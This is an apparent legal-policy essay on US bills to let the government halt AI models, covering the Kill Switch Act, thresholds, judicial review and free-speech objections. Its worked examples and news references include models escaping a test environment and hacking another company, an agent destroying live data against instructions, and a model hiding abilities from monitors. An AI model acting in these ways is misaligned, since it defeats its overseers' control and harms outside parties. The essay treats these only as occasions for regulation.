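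Judges might read the phrase narrowly, since the figures of ten deaths and $100 million suggest Congress had disasters in mind. The government would answer that Congress attached those figures to only one of the four kinds of incident. The July version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, has better wording. It counts a model's deception of its developer as a critical safety incident only if the deception subverts controls and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026).

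In another respect the trigger is narrower than the bill's supporters suggest, because the emergency clause requires that an incident has already occurred. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said the bill would let the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But the words "credible risk" appear only in a passage about the tools that companies should keep ready.

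The bill might not cover the two events that Lieu's office said it would address. The first, the jailbreak of Fable 5, had caused no reported disaster, and the Amazon researchers' work could count as testing, which the bill excludes. The second happened in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment during an internal evaluation and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reported. The bill says that red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, takes place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the test ended when the models escaped. That is the better reading, but the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that the exclusion does not apply once a system affects outsiders.

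The yearly redefinition creates a different problem, because the bill sets no limit on how far the thresholds can move. The Secretary may consider any factor the Secretary "determines relevant", and could try to cut the revenue threshold to $5 million or raise it until a favoured company was exempt. Some updating is necessary because, as with California's vetoed bill, cheaper computing would let dangerous systems fall below the cost threshold. The text lets officials redefine only which companies and systems are covered, though Roll Call wrote that CISA would also decide which incidents are.

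In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the telephone-subsidy case, the FCC could change which services it paid for only under criteria set by Congress. A court might uphold this clause by reading "update" as narrowly as Chief Justice Roberts read "modify", so that officials could adjust the figures but not abandon them. A safer clause would let the Secretary change the computing threshold only to keep pace with prices.

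The missing expiry date is the bill's most serious weakness. A company could argue that a shutdown stops being proportionate once the danger has passed, but it must petition the court within 60 days of the order. If the order became unjustified in the fifth month, the company would already have missed the deadline. It could ask the Secretary to lift the order and try to challenge a refusal, but the bill does not provide for this.

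The 60-day limit also applies to the company's filing, not to the court's ruling. The D.C. Circuit ruled on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic more than six months after the department issued it. The bill does not bar the court from suspending an order while it decides, but it sets no standard of review and does not require the Secretary to give the company reasons. The Secretary must report to Congress on the incident and each action ordered, which would help legislators check the decision, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. Only the company may petition under the bill, so a customer such as Legion LegalTech would need another way to challenge an order in court.

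The fines would work better on smaller companies than on larger ones. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so a $20 million fine would take about two weeks' revenue for each day of defiance. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year would take in more each day than the maximum fine, so the government might need a court order to make it comply. The bill also forgives any violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This exception also covers emergency orders, so a developer whose off switch failed might escape fines of up to $600 million while the model kept running.

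### A public model that causes $150 million in damage

A developer used $300 million worth of computing to build a model. It began selling access to the model last year and earned $2 billion from it that year. In March, a shipping company tells an agent built on the model to remove duplicate records. The agent instead deletes the live booking data for several ports, and the disruption costs $150 million.

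The bill covers this case. The system is above the computing threshold, and the developer runs it, offers it to others and earned more than $500 million from it last year. The deletion happened outside testing, nobody intended it, and the damage exceeds $100 million. The Secretary could probably justify a full shutdown at first, but should narrow the order if investigators find that the fault affected only agents with permission to change databases. The bill expressly allows officials to suspend a particular "use pattern".

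The developer could argue that $60 million of the $150 million loss came from the ports' failure to keep backups, so the agent caused only $90 million, which is below the $100 million threshold. But the government could then rely on the loss-of-control clause, since the agent disobeyed its instructions in a setting related to critical infrastructure. The threshold therefore protects developers less than it seems to. Anthropic's proposed law would start at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. This accident would fall well short of that if the $150 million loss were the only harm.

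The result is less certain if the developer released the model this January. The bill counts revenue from "such technology" in the previous calendar year, and the new model had none. The government would argue that the phrase covers all the developer's systems above the computing threshold, and a court might agree. But if the phrase covers only the model in question, every new model would be exempt until the calendar year after its release. Congress could prevent the dispute by counting revenue from all of a company's AI systems.

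### An unreleased model that improves quickly

The same developer is now training a successor on its own servers and has used $400 million of computing. The new model helps design its own training, and its scores on AI research tasks have doubled in three weeks. The Secretary fears that the developer will soon be unable to control the model and wants the training stopped.

The developer would argue that it is not a covered entity for this model, because it has not offered the model to anyone or earned anything from it. The government could reasonably answer that the developer already qualifies because of its public model, and that the bill's phrase "a covered technology of such covered entity" could include an unreleased model.

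The Secretary would find it much harder to show a covered incident. The new model has not resisted a shutdown, caused damage or hidden anything, and its developer intended its rapid improvement. The phrase "another high-stakes context" does not help, because it applies only to a system that disobeys instructions. The Secretary would have to argue that improvement this fast is itself a loss of control, although the definition requires an unintended goal.

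The bill's remedies cover running a model and giving people access to it, but none mentions training. An order to stop running the model would interrupt training methods in which the model produces answers and learns from how they are graded, but other methods could continue. The Secretary could argue that "shut down such technology" includes stopping a training run, but after the eviction and student-debt rulings, a court would probably hesitate to read such a large power into those words.

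A developer could cite other proposals that treat this danger separately as modest evidence that the Kill Switch Act does not cover it. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would have the government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), track how well AI systems can develop their successors. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has a blueprint for a law that would let the government go to court to halt a system's development or its use inside the company.

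The government's case would be stronger if the model concealed an ability from the developer's monitors during training. That would be a covered incident unless a court decided that training was structured testing. The dispute would then mostly be about whether the Secretary could stop the training or only the use of the model.

### The other bills before Congress

Three broader bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

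| Bill | Power to stop a model | Reach before release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security may order a shutdown after a covered incident | Doubtful | Introduced in the House on July 23 |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce may block a release and issue emergency halts | Tests before internal use; limits on the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft |
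| MONITOR Act | No release without approval | Approval needed before release | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 |
| FRONTIER Act | The government may block dangerous models | July text covers oversight of development | Introduced in July; Rep. Trahan has since revised it |

The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with models in training. It would let CAISI hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources used to develop frontier models. Government evaluators would also test models before developers used them internally. The Act would give officials a clear remedy that the Kill Switch Act lacks, but a court would still ask what criteria CAISI must follow in setting the limits.

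Most of these measures would start only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this power as covering models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That trigger would let officials act before anyone was hurt, but it would be almost as vague as "loss of control" if the final text did not define the danger. Of the three broader bills, this is the only one with sponsors from both parties. Jacobs and Don Beyer are Democrats, and Celeste Maloy is a Republican.

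Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release that Targeted News Service carried. The bill's licensing system would bar a developer from releasing a model without approval, so the government could keep the model off the market without proving an emergency. A developer that kept a powerful model for its own use might not need approval.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the Kill Switch Act, with four cosponsors from both parties (*Congress moves at tech pace*). *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. The bill's stated purpose includes oversight of the "development and deployment" of frontier AI (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*), so the government could at least argue that Congress had considered models still in training. Hashim and colleagues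 report that Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version, which sets no binding federal safety standards. If the government blocked a model under that version, the developer could ask what standard the model had failed.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the government could block a model's release under the bill, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not yet published a text. Unlike the three broader bills, theirs would override state AI laws.

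The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet department for AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A ban needs no emergency trigger because Congress makes the decision itself, but companies and courts would have to know exactly what "superintelligence" means.

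None of these bills is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### A model clause

A halt statute could keep the best parts of the Kill Switch Act and fill most of its gaps in four short paragraphs:

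> (1) The Secretary of Homeland Security may order a developer to suspend the training, internal use, release or operation of an identified AI system if the Secretary finds in writing that the system has (a) caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, or (b) failed a test that the Secretary has designated by rule as showing that a system could cause such harm.
>
> (2) The order may cover later versions with the same fault. It shall restrict no more than the danger requires.
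>
> (3) The order expires after 30 days. The Secretary may renew it once, for 30 days, on new written findings, but may not issue another order over the same danger unless Congress authorises it by law.
>
> (4) While the order is in force, the developer or an affected customer may petition the D.C. Circuit, which shall decide within 20 days whether substantial evidence supports the findings.

| Phrase | Reason |
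|---|---|
| "training, internal use, release or operation" | Names the most drastic measures, so officials need not find them in general words |
| "an identified AI system" | Prevents an order to a whole industry |
| "finds in writing" | Gives the court reasons to examine |
| "at least 10 deaths or $100 million" | Sets a minimum harm for every order, including one over loss of control |
| "failed a test" | Lets officials act before a disaster |
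| "designated by rule" | Keeps the tests current while Congress fixes the harm they must measure |
| "later versions with the same fault" | Stops a developer from avoiding the order with a minor update |
| "no more than the danger requires" | Keeps the Kill Switch Act's proportionality rule |
| "expires after 30 days" | Makes officials justify a longer halt with new evidence |
| "may not issue another order over the same danger" | Prevents the repeated declarations that the Wisconsin court rejected in *Fabick v. Evers* |
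| "while the order is in force" | Allows a challenge in the second month, when the evidence may have changed |
| "or an affected customer" | Lets a business that depends on the model sue even if the developer does not |
| "within 20 days" | Allows slightly longer than the California court took over Anthropic's injunction, and ends before the first order expires |

Congress could choose different figures, and a higher damage threshold would make orders rarer. A guaranteed vote in each house would reduce the chance that the 60-day maximum ends an order too early.

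Under this clause the Secretary could halt the model that deleted the ports' data. The Secretary could also stop the training of the unreleased model if it failed a designated test, for example by planning a cyberattack that could shut down a city's power. Fast improvement alone would not justify a halt. To change that, Congress would have to set a limit on how quickly a model may improve and make exceeding it a separate trigger.

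## The argument for explicit halt statutes, with its objections

The case for passing a law like that model clause, instead of relying on older powers, rests on five premises:

1. Courts require clear authority for government measures of great consequence.
2. An AI halt is such a measure.
3. Existing statutes do not clearly authorise AI halts.
4. A halt statute does.
5. Narrow drafting reduces the constitutional objections that remain.

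If all five are true, an AI halt is likelier to survive a court challenge under a halt statute than as an improvised halt.

The student-debt ruling shows that courts require clear authority from Congress for large domestic measures, and the tariff ruling shows that a president can also lose under ordinary statutory interpretation. It is less certain that courts require clear authority in foreign affairs, and general statutory wording is sometimes enough, as it was when the Supreme Court allowed the vaccine rule for health workers.

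Whether an AI halt raises a major question depends on its size. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, are certain that a federal system for approving AI models would raise one, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. Suspending one model for a month might not. The argument for explicit halt statutes is weakest for small orders like this, but even a small order is unlawful if the statute's words do not cover it. Judge Lin ruled against one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic partly on that ground.

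Existing statutes cover some AI halts better than others. Export law can support an order against sending a model's weights abroad, but not a domestic shutdown. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing national defence supplies. The act lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones, allocate materials and facilities, forbid hoarding and demand information from companies. Mark and Scher think a generous court might let the president use it to make cloud companies serve vetted customers first, or report large training runs. But they doubt that a power to increase supply includes a power to restrict the release of a model. Nobody challenged Biden's use of the act before President Trump revoked the order, so the courts never ruled on it.

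A halt statute provides clear authority almost by definition, but only for the acts it names. The AI Kill Switch Act does not name training. Narrow drafting helps most against the claim that Congress has given away its lawmaking power. It helps less against claims for compensation, and it cannot remove a free speech objection.

### One app, two bans

The government's two attempts to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, come close to testing the whole argument. On August 6, 2020, President Trump used IEEPA, the emergency law he later used for tariffs, to prohibit transactions with the app's owner, ByteDance. On September 18, the Commerce Department published five prohibitions, the first of which would have required app stores to stop distributing TikTok at midnight on September 27.

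In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, Judge Nichols (2020) blocked that prohibition hours before it was due to start. IEEPA does not let the president regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of "informational materials" such as films, photographs and news feeds, and he found that users' videos qualified. The government argued that it was only restricting dealings between businesses, but Nichols answered that the prohibitions were meant to reduce the number of American users, eventually to zero.

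In April 2024 Congress passed a law that named TikTok and ByteDance and banned the app unless ByteDance sold it within 270 days. TikTok could not plausibly argue that the law didn't cover it, so the company and a group of its users relied on the First Amendment. The Supreme Court rejected their claim 9–0 in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the ban was due to begin (SCOTUSblog, *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*).

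The comparison is imperfect evidence for explicit statutes. The 2020 ban failed because of a specific exception in IEEPA, not because the law was vague. The Court stressed that its 2025 ruling was narrow and depended on a foreign adversary's control of the app, a rationale that would not help the government against an American AI developer. Congress also took more than three and a half years to replace the ban that Nichols blocked.

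### An unlawful order can still work

That delay is the best argument for relying on broad old powers and acting fast. Even if a court eventually rules against the government, the order may already have served its purpose. A company may also comply without suing, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

| Measure | Issued | Ruling against it | Days | In force meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC eviction ban | Sep 4, 2020 | Aug 26, 2021 | 356 | Yes, except for three days in summer 2021 |
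| OSHA vaccine-or-test rule | Nov 5, 2021 | Jan 13, 2022 | 69 | Barely; an appeals court suspended it for most of the first six weeks |
| Wisconsin's second stay-at-home order | Apr 16, 2020 | May 13, 2020 | 27 | Yes, from April 24 |
| Michigan emergency, as redeclared | Apr 30, 2020 | Oct 2, 2020 | 155 | Yes |
| Student-debt cancellation | Aug 24, 2022 | Jun 30, 2023 | 310 | No; lower courts blocked it before the government cancelled any debt |
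| First TikTok ban | Aug 6, 2020 | Sep 27, 2020 | 52 | No |

The eviction ban ran for almost a year, and Wisconsin's residents had been under stay-at-home orders for 50 days, counting from Andrea Palm's first order, when the court ruled. If an AI halt is meant to give a developer three weeks to fix a fault, an unlawful order could well stay in force that long.

But officials can't count on that. Courts stopped the debt plan and the TikTok ban before either took effect, and suspended the OSHA rule a day after its publication. The outcome depended on whether a judge was willing to suspend the measure early, which officials could not know in advance. A developer losing millions of dollars a day would ask for an injunction at once. It might win while the model was still dangerous, and given the *Darby* ruling on the eviction ban, the government might also owe it compensation.

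Officials therefore have good reason to use an old power for speed if an emergency comes before Congress has passed a halt statute. Speed is a weak argument against passing one, though, because an order under a halt statute can be just as quick.

That is true only if the statute is ready to use. The model clause lets the Secretary halt a model that has failed a designated test, but officials would first have to designate the tests by rule. By Mark and Scher's figures, White House review and public comment could take 210 to 360 days if officials used all the review time, not counting the time to write the rule. Congress can waive the review and comment steps, and probably should for the first set of tests.

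### Narrow laws and failed bills

Passing a narrow law can also weaken the government's other powers, because judges sometimes infer from a list of permitted actions that the legislature meant to exclude the rest. If Congress let the Secretary halt a model after it caused ten deaths, the developer of a model that had killed nobody could argue that Congress had decided against halting such models, and that officials may not use export law to get around that decision.

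Chief Justice Roberts used similar reasoning against the tariffs when he compared IEEPA with trade laws that expressly allow duties and limit them. Challengers could use a halt statute to make the same kind of comparison.

Even proposing a law carries some risk, because courts have counted failed bills against the government. In the 1952 steel seizure case, the Supreme Court noted that Congress had rejected a 1947 amendment that would have allowed such seizures in emergencies. Later rulings on the EPA's power-plant rule and student-debt relief also cited failed proposals for similar programmes. If the AI Kill Switch Act lapses in January 2027, a developer could argue that Congress considered a shutdown power and declined to grant it.

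A failed bill is usually weak evidence that Congress meant to withhold a power. Most bills die without a vote, and a legislator might oppose one because the government seems to have the power already. The 1947 amendment was better evidence because Congress considered it and voted it down. In the recent cases, failed bills supported a conclusion the Court also reached on other grounds, so a failed halt bill would most weaken the legal case for improvised halts that were already doubtful.

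Congress could limit the damage from a narrow law by stating that it does not affect powers under other statutes. But then officials could avoid the law's time limit and trigger by using export controls instead. A better provision would preserve export law for transfers of weights and technology abroad, and make the halt statute the only basis for stopping Americans from using a model at home. The government would lose some flexibility, but where its existing authority is weakest.

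### Code, weights and answers as speech

Congress has no more power than an agency to suppress protected speech. After the June 2026 order, the AI policy writer Dean Ball called First Amendment questions the most important in AI law, and asked who outside the labs could bring a case (Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*). Users probably can, since TikTok's users were parties in the 2025 case, and users of WeChat, another Chinese app, won an injunction on free-speech grounds against a similar ban in September 2020.

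A court would first have to decide whether a halt restricts speech. That may depend on whether the order applies to a model's code, its weights or its answers.

Around 2000, three federal appeals courts held that source code, the version of a program that people can read, can be protected speech. One of them, the Second Circuit, still upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did.

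In February 2026, the Third Circuit went further in a case about files for 3D-printing guns. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, and that courts must look at what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom through it, and for what purpose. She observed that robbing a bank is not speech, even though it may be an excellent way to teach bank robbery.

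Defense Distributed (2026), the company that publishes the files, asked the Supreme Court in August to review that decision, arguing that appeals courts now disagree. The Court told New Jersey to respond, according to *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026).

Model weights look much more like functional code than like an essay. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that they are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot read, and that they mainly tell a computer what to do. Mark and Scher agree, although they expect courts to protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss. Another essay in the same legal publication, Lawfare, argues that language models are themselves pure speech. The digital-rights group EFF, which fought export controls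 on encryption in the 1990s, objects to controls on language models because people need them to express themselves.

Rozenshtein has the better argument about weights, but he accepts a version of EFF's point. The government could not ban a video game merely because nobody reads its object code, and people may likewise have a right to use a model. Such a right would matter most for an order to stop running a service, since most users never handle the weights.

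Courts have barely begun to consider whether a model's answers are speech. In a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge let the company assert its users' speech rights, but wrote that it had not explained why words "strung together by an LLM" are speech. The case settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could review that decision, according to *The Listener's First Amendment*. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls the judge's conclusion contrary to law and logic.

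Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's answers as the speech of its users, or as information they have a right to receive, but not as the model's own speech. That seems the most likely outcome, because the Supreme Court has long protected listeners as well as speakers. A developer would then have a serious free-speech claim against an order to shut down a public chatbot, but a much weaker one against an order to stop a training run, which produces no answers for the public.

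### Why the government wants the halt

If a halt does restrict speech, the government's reason for it helps determine which test a court applies. A rule that targets speech for its content must pass strict scrutiny. A content-neutral rule faces a milder test. It must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

The Supreme Court applied the milder test to the TikTok law because the government wanted to keep users' personal data from China, regardless of what their videos said. The Court also noted that TikTok could not avoid the ban by changing its speech.

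Some AI halts would fit that reasoning. If a model breaks into hospital computers, the government can stop it for what it does. But if a model explains how to make a dangerous virus, the government is objecting to what the answers contain, and the developer could get the halt lifted by changing them. Similarly, in June 2026, Commerce withdrew its controls after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the jailbreak. A developer could cite the TikTok ruling to argue that a halt prompted by a model's answers is based on content and must pass strict scrutiny.

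The government might still win. The D.C. Circuit upheld the TikTok law even assuming that strict scrutiny applied. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress ban teaching terrorist groups peaceful ways to resolve disputes, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think the comparison works better for AI help with biological weapons than for loss of control, which some judges may find too abstract. Since they wrote in September 2025, however, OpenAI's models have escaped a test environment and hacked another company, so the danger of losing control would now be easier to demonstrate.

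### When a licence is a prior restraint

A prior restraint forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards, and courts presume it is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read the case as requiring the government to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

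In 1979, a federal judge found that this standard was met when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published the information. An order against publishing a model's weights could fail in the same way if someone leaked a single copy.

A licensing rule is a prior restraint if it requires people to get official permission before they speak. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a model is released, so it would impose a prior restraint if releasing a model counts as speech. A prior restraint can still be constitutional, but Mark and Scher list four safeguards it needs: clear standards for granting or refusing permission, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A content-neutral rule about the time, place or manner of speech, such as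 a permit system for events in a park, needs fewer safeguards.

An order to stop a model after a disaster is less like censorship than an order to stop one for failing a test of what it will tell people. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop because of prostitution on the premises, although the closure also stopped the sale of books. A model that had shut down a power grid would be in much the same position as the bookshop, but a model halted for failing such a test would not.

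The model clause provides three of the four safeguards. It defines the harm that justifies a halt, gives the developer access to a court and requires a ruling within 20 days. But the developer has to bring the case, and the Secretary's findings stand if substantial evidence supports them. When a halt is based on the content of a model's answers, Congress should make the government prove that the halt is necessary.

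### Changing the doctrine or voting faster

Some critics would rather change the major questions doctrine than write statutes to satisfy it. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023), by two former Federal Communications Commission officials, argues that the Court should limit or reverse the doctrine so that Congress can set goals and leave the details to an expert agency. Both officials worked on the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which Justice Scalia called a "model of ambiguity", and they think explicit AI legislation may be nearly impossible to pass because vague wording wins votes.

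They are right about the politics, since none of the AI bills in Congress is close to becoming law. But the Court is unlikely to abandon a doctrine that six justices applied in 2023. Even if it did, courts using ordinary interpretation would still strike down an order that the statute's words did not cover. The Court upheld the 1996 act's telephone subsidies in 2025 because Congress had clearly granted the power and set some limits, although it left many details open. As a compromise, a halt statute could likewise be explicit about the power to stop a model and vaguer about how officials should test one.

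An article published by the Cato Institute proposes that when a court strikes down a regulation only because Congress had not authorised it clearly enough, Congress could supply the authority by quickly passing a short resolution. The procedure would resemble the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which Congress uses to cancel new regulations. Senators could not amend or filibuster the resolution, debate would last at most ten hours, and a simple majority would be enough. If a committee had not acted within 20 days, 30 senators could force the resolution out of committee. The president would still have to sign it, and the agency could then reissue its rule.

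The proposal is narrower than the Supreme Court Review Act, a bill from Senate Democrats that would create a fast track for responding to any Supreme Court decision interpreting a federal statute. The article argues that some Republicans might accept the narrower version because Congress itself would make the major decisions.

As written, the proposal would do little to help the government halt an AI model. It covers regulations, but the government would probably halt a model by an order to one company. It also applies only if the court found the agency's reading of the statute plausible. If a judge held that answering a prompt is plainly not an "export", Congress could not use the fast track. The vote would also come after the government had lost in court, when the model might already be running again.

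Congress could hold the vote earlier. A law could require officials to notify Congress on the day they order any AI halt, guarantee a vote in both houses within 30 days under the same fast-track rules, and end the halt if Congress did not approve it. Since the law would grant no new power, it might be easier to pass than a halt statute. But until Congress voted, an improvised halt would still depend on the old statute, and a court could block it.
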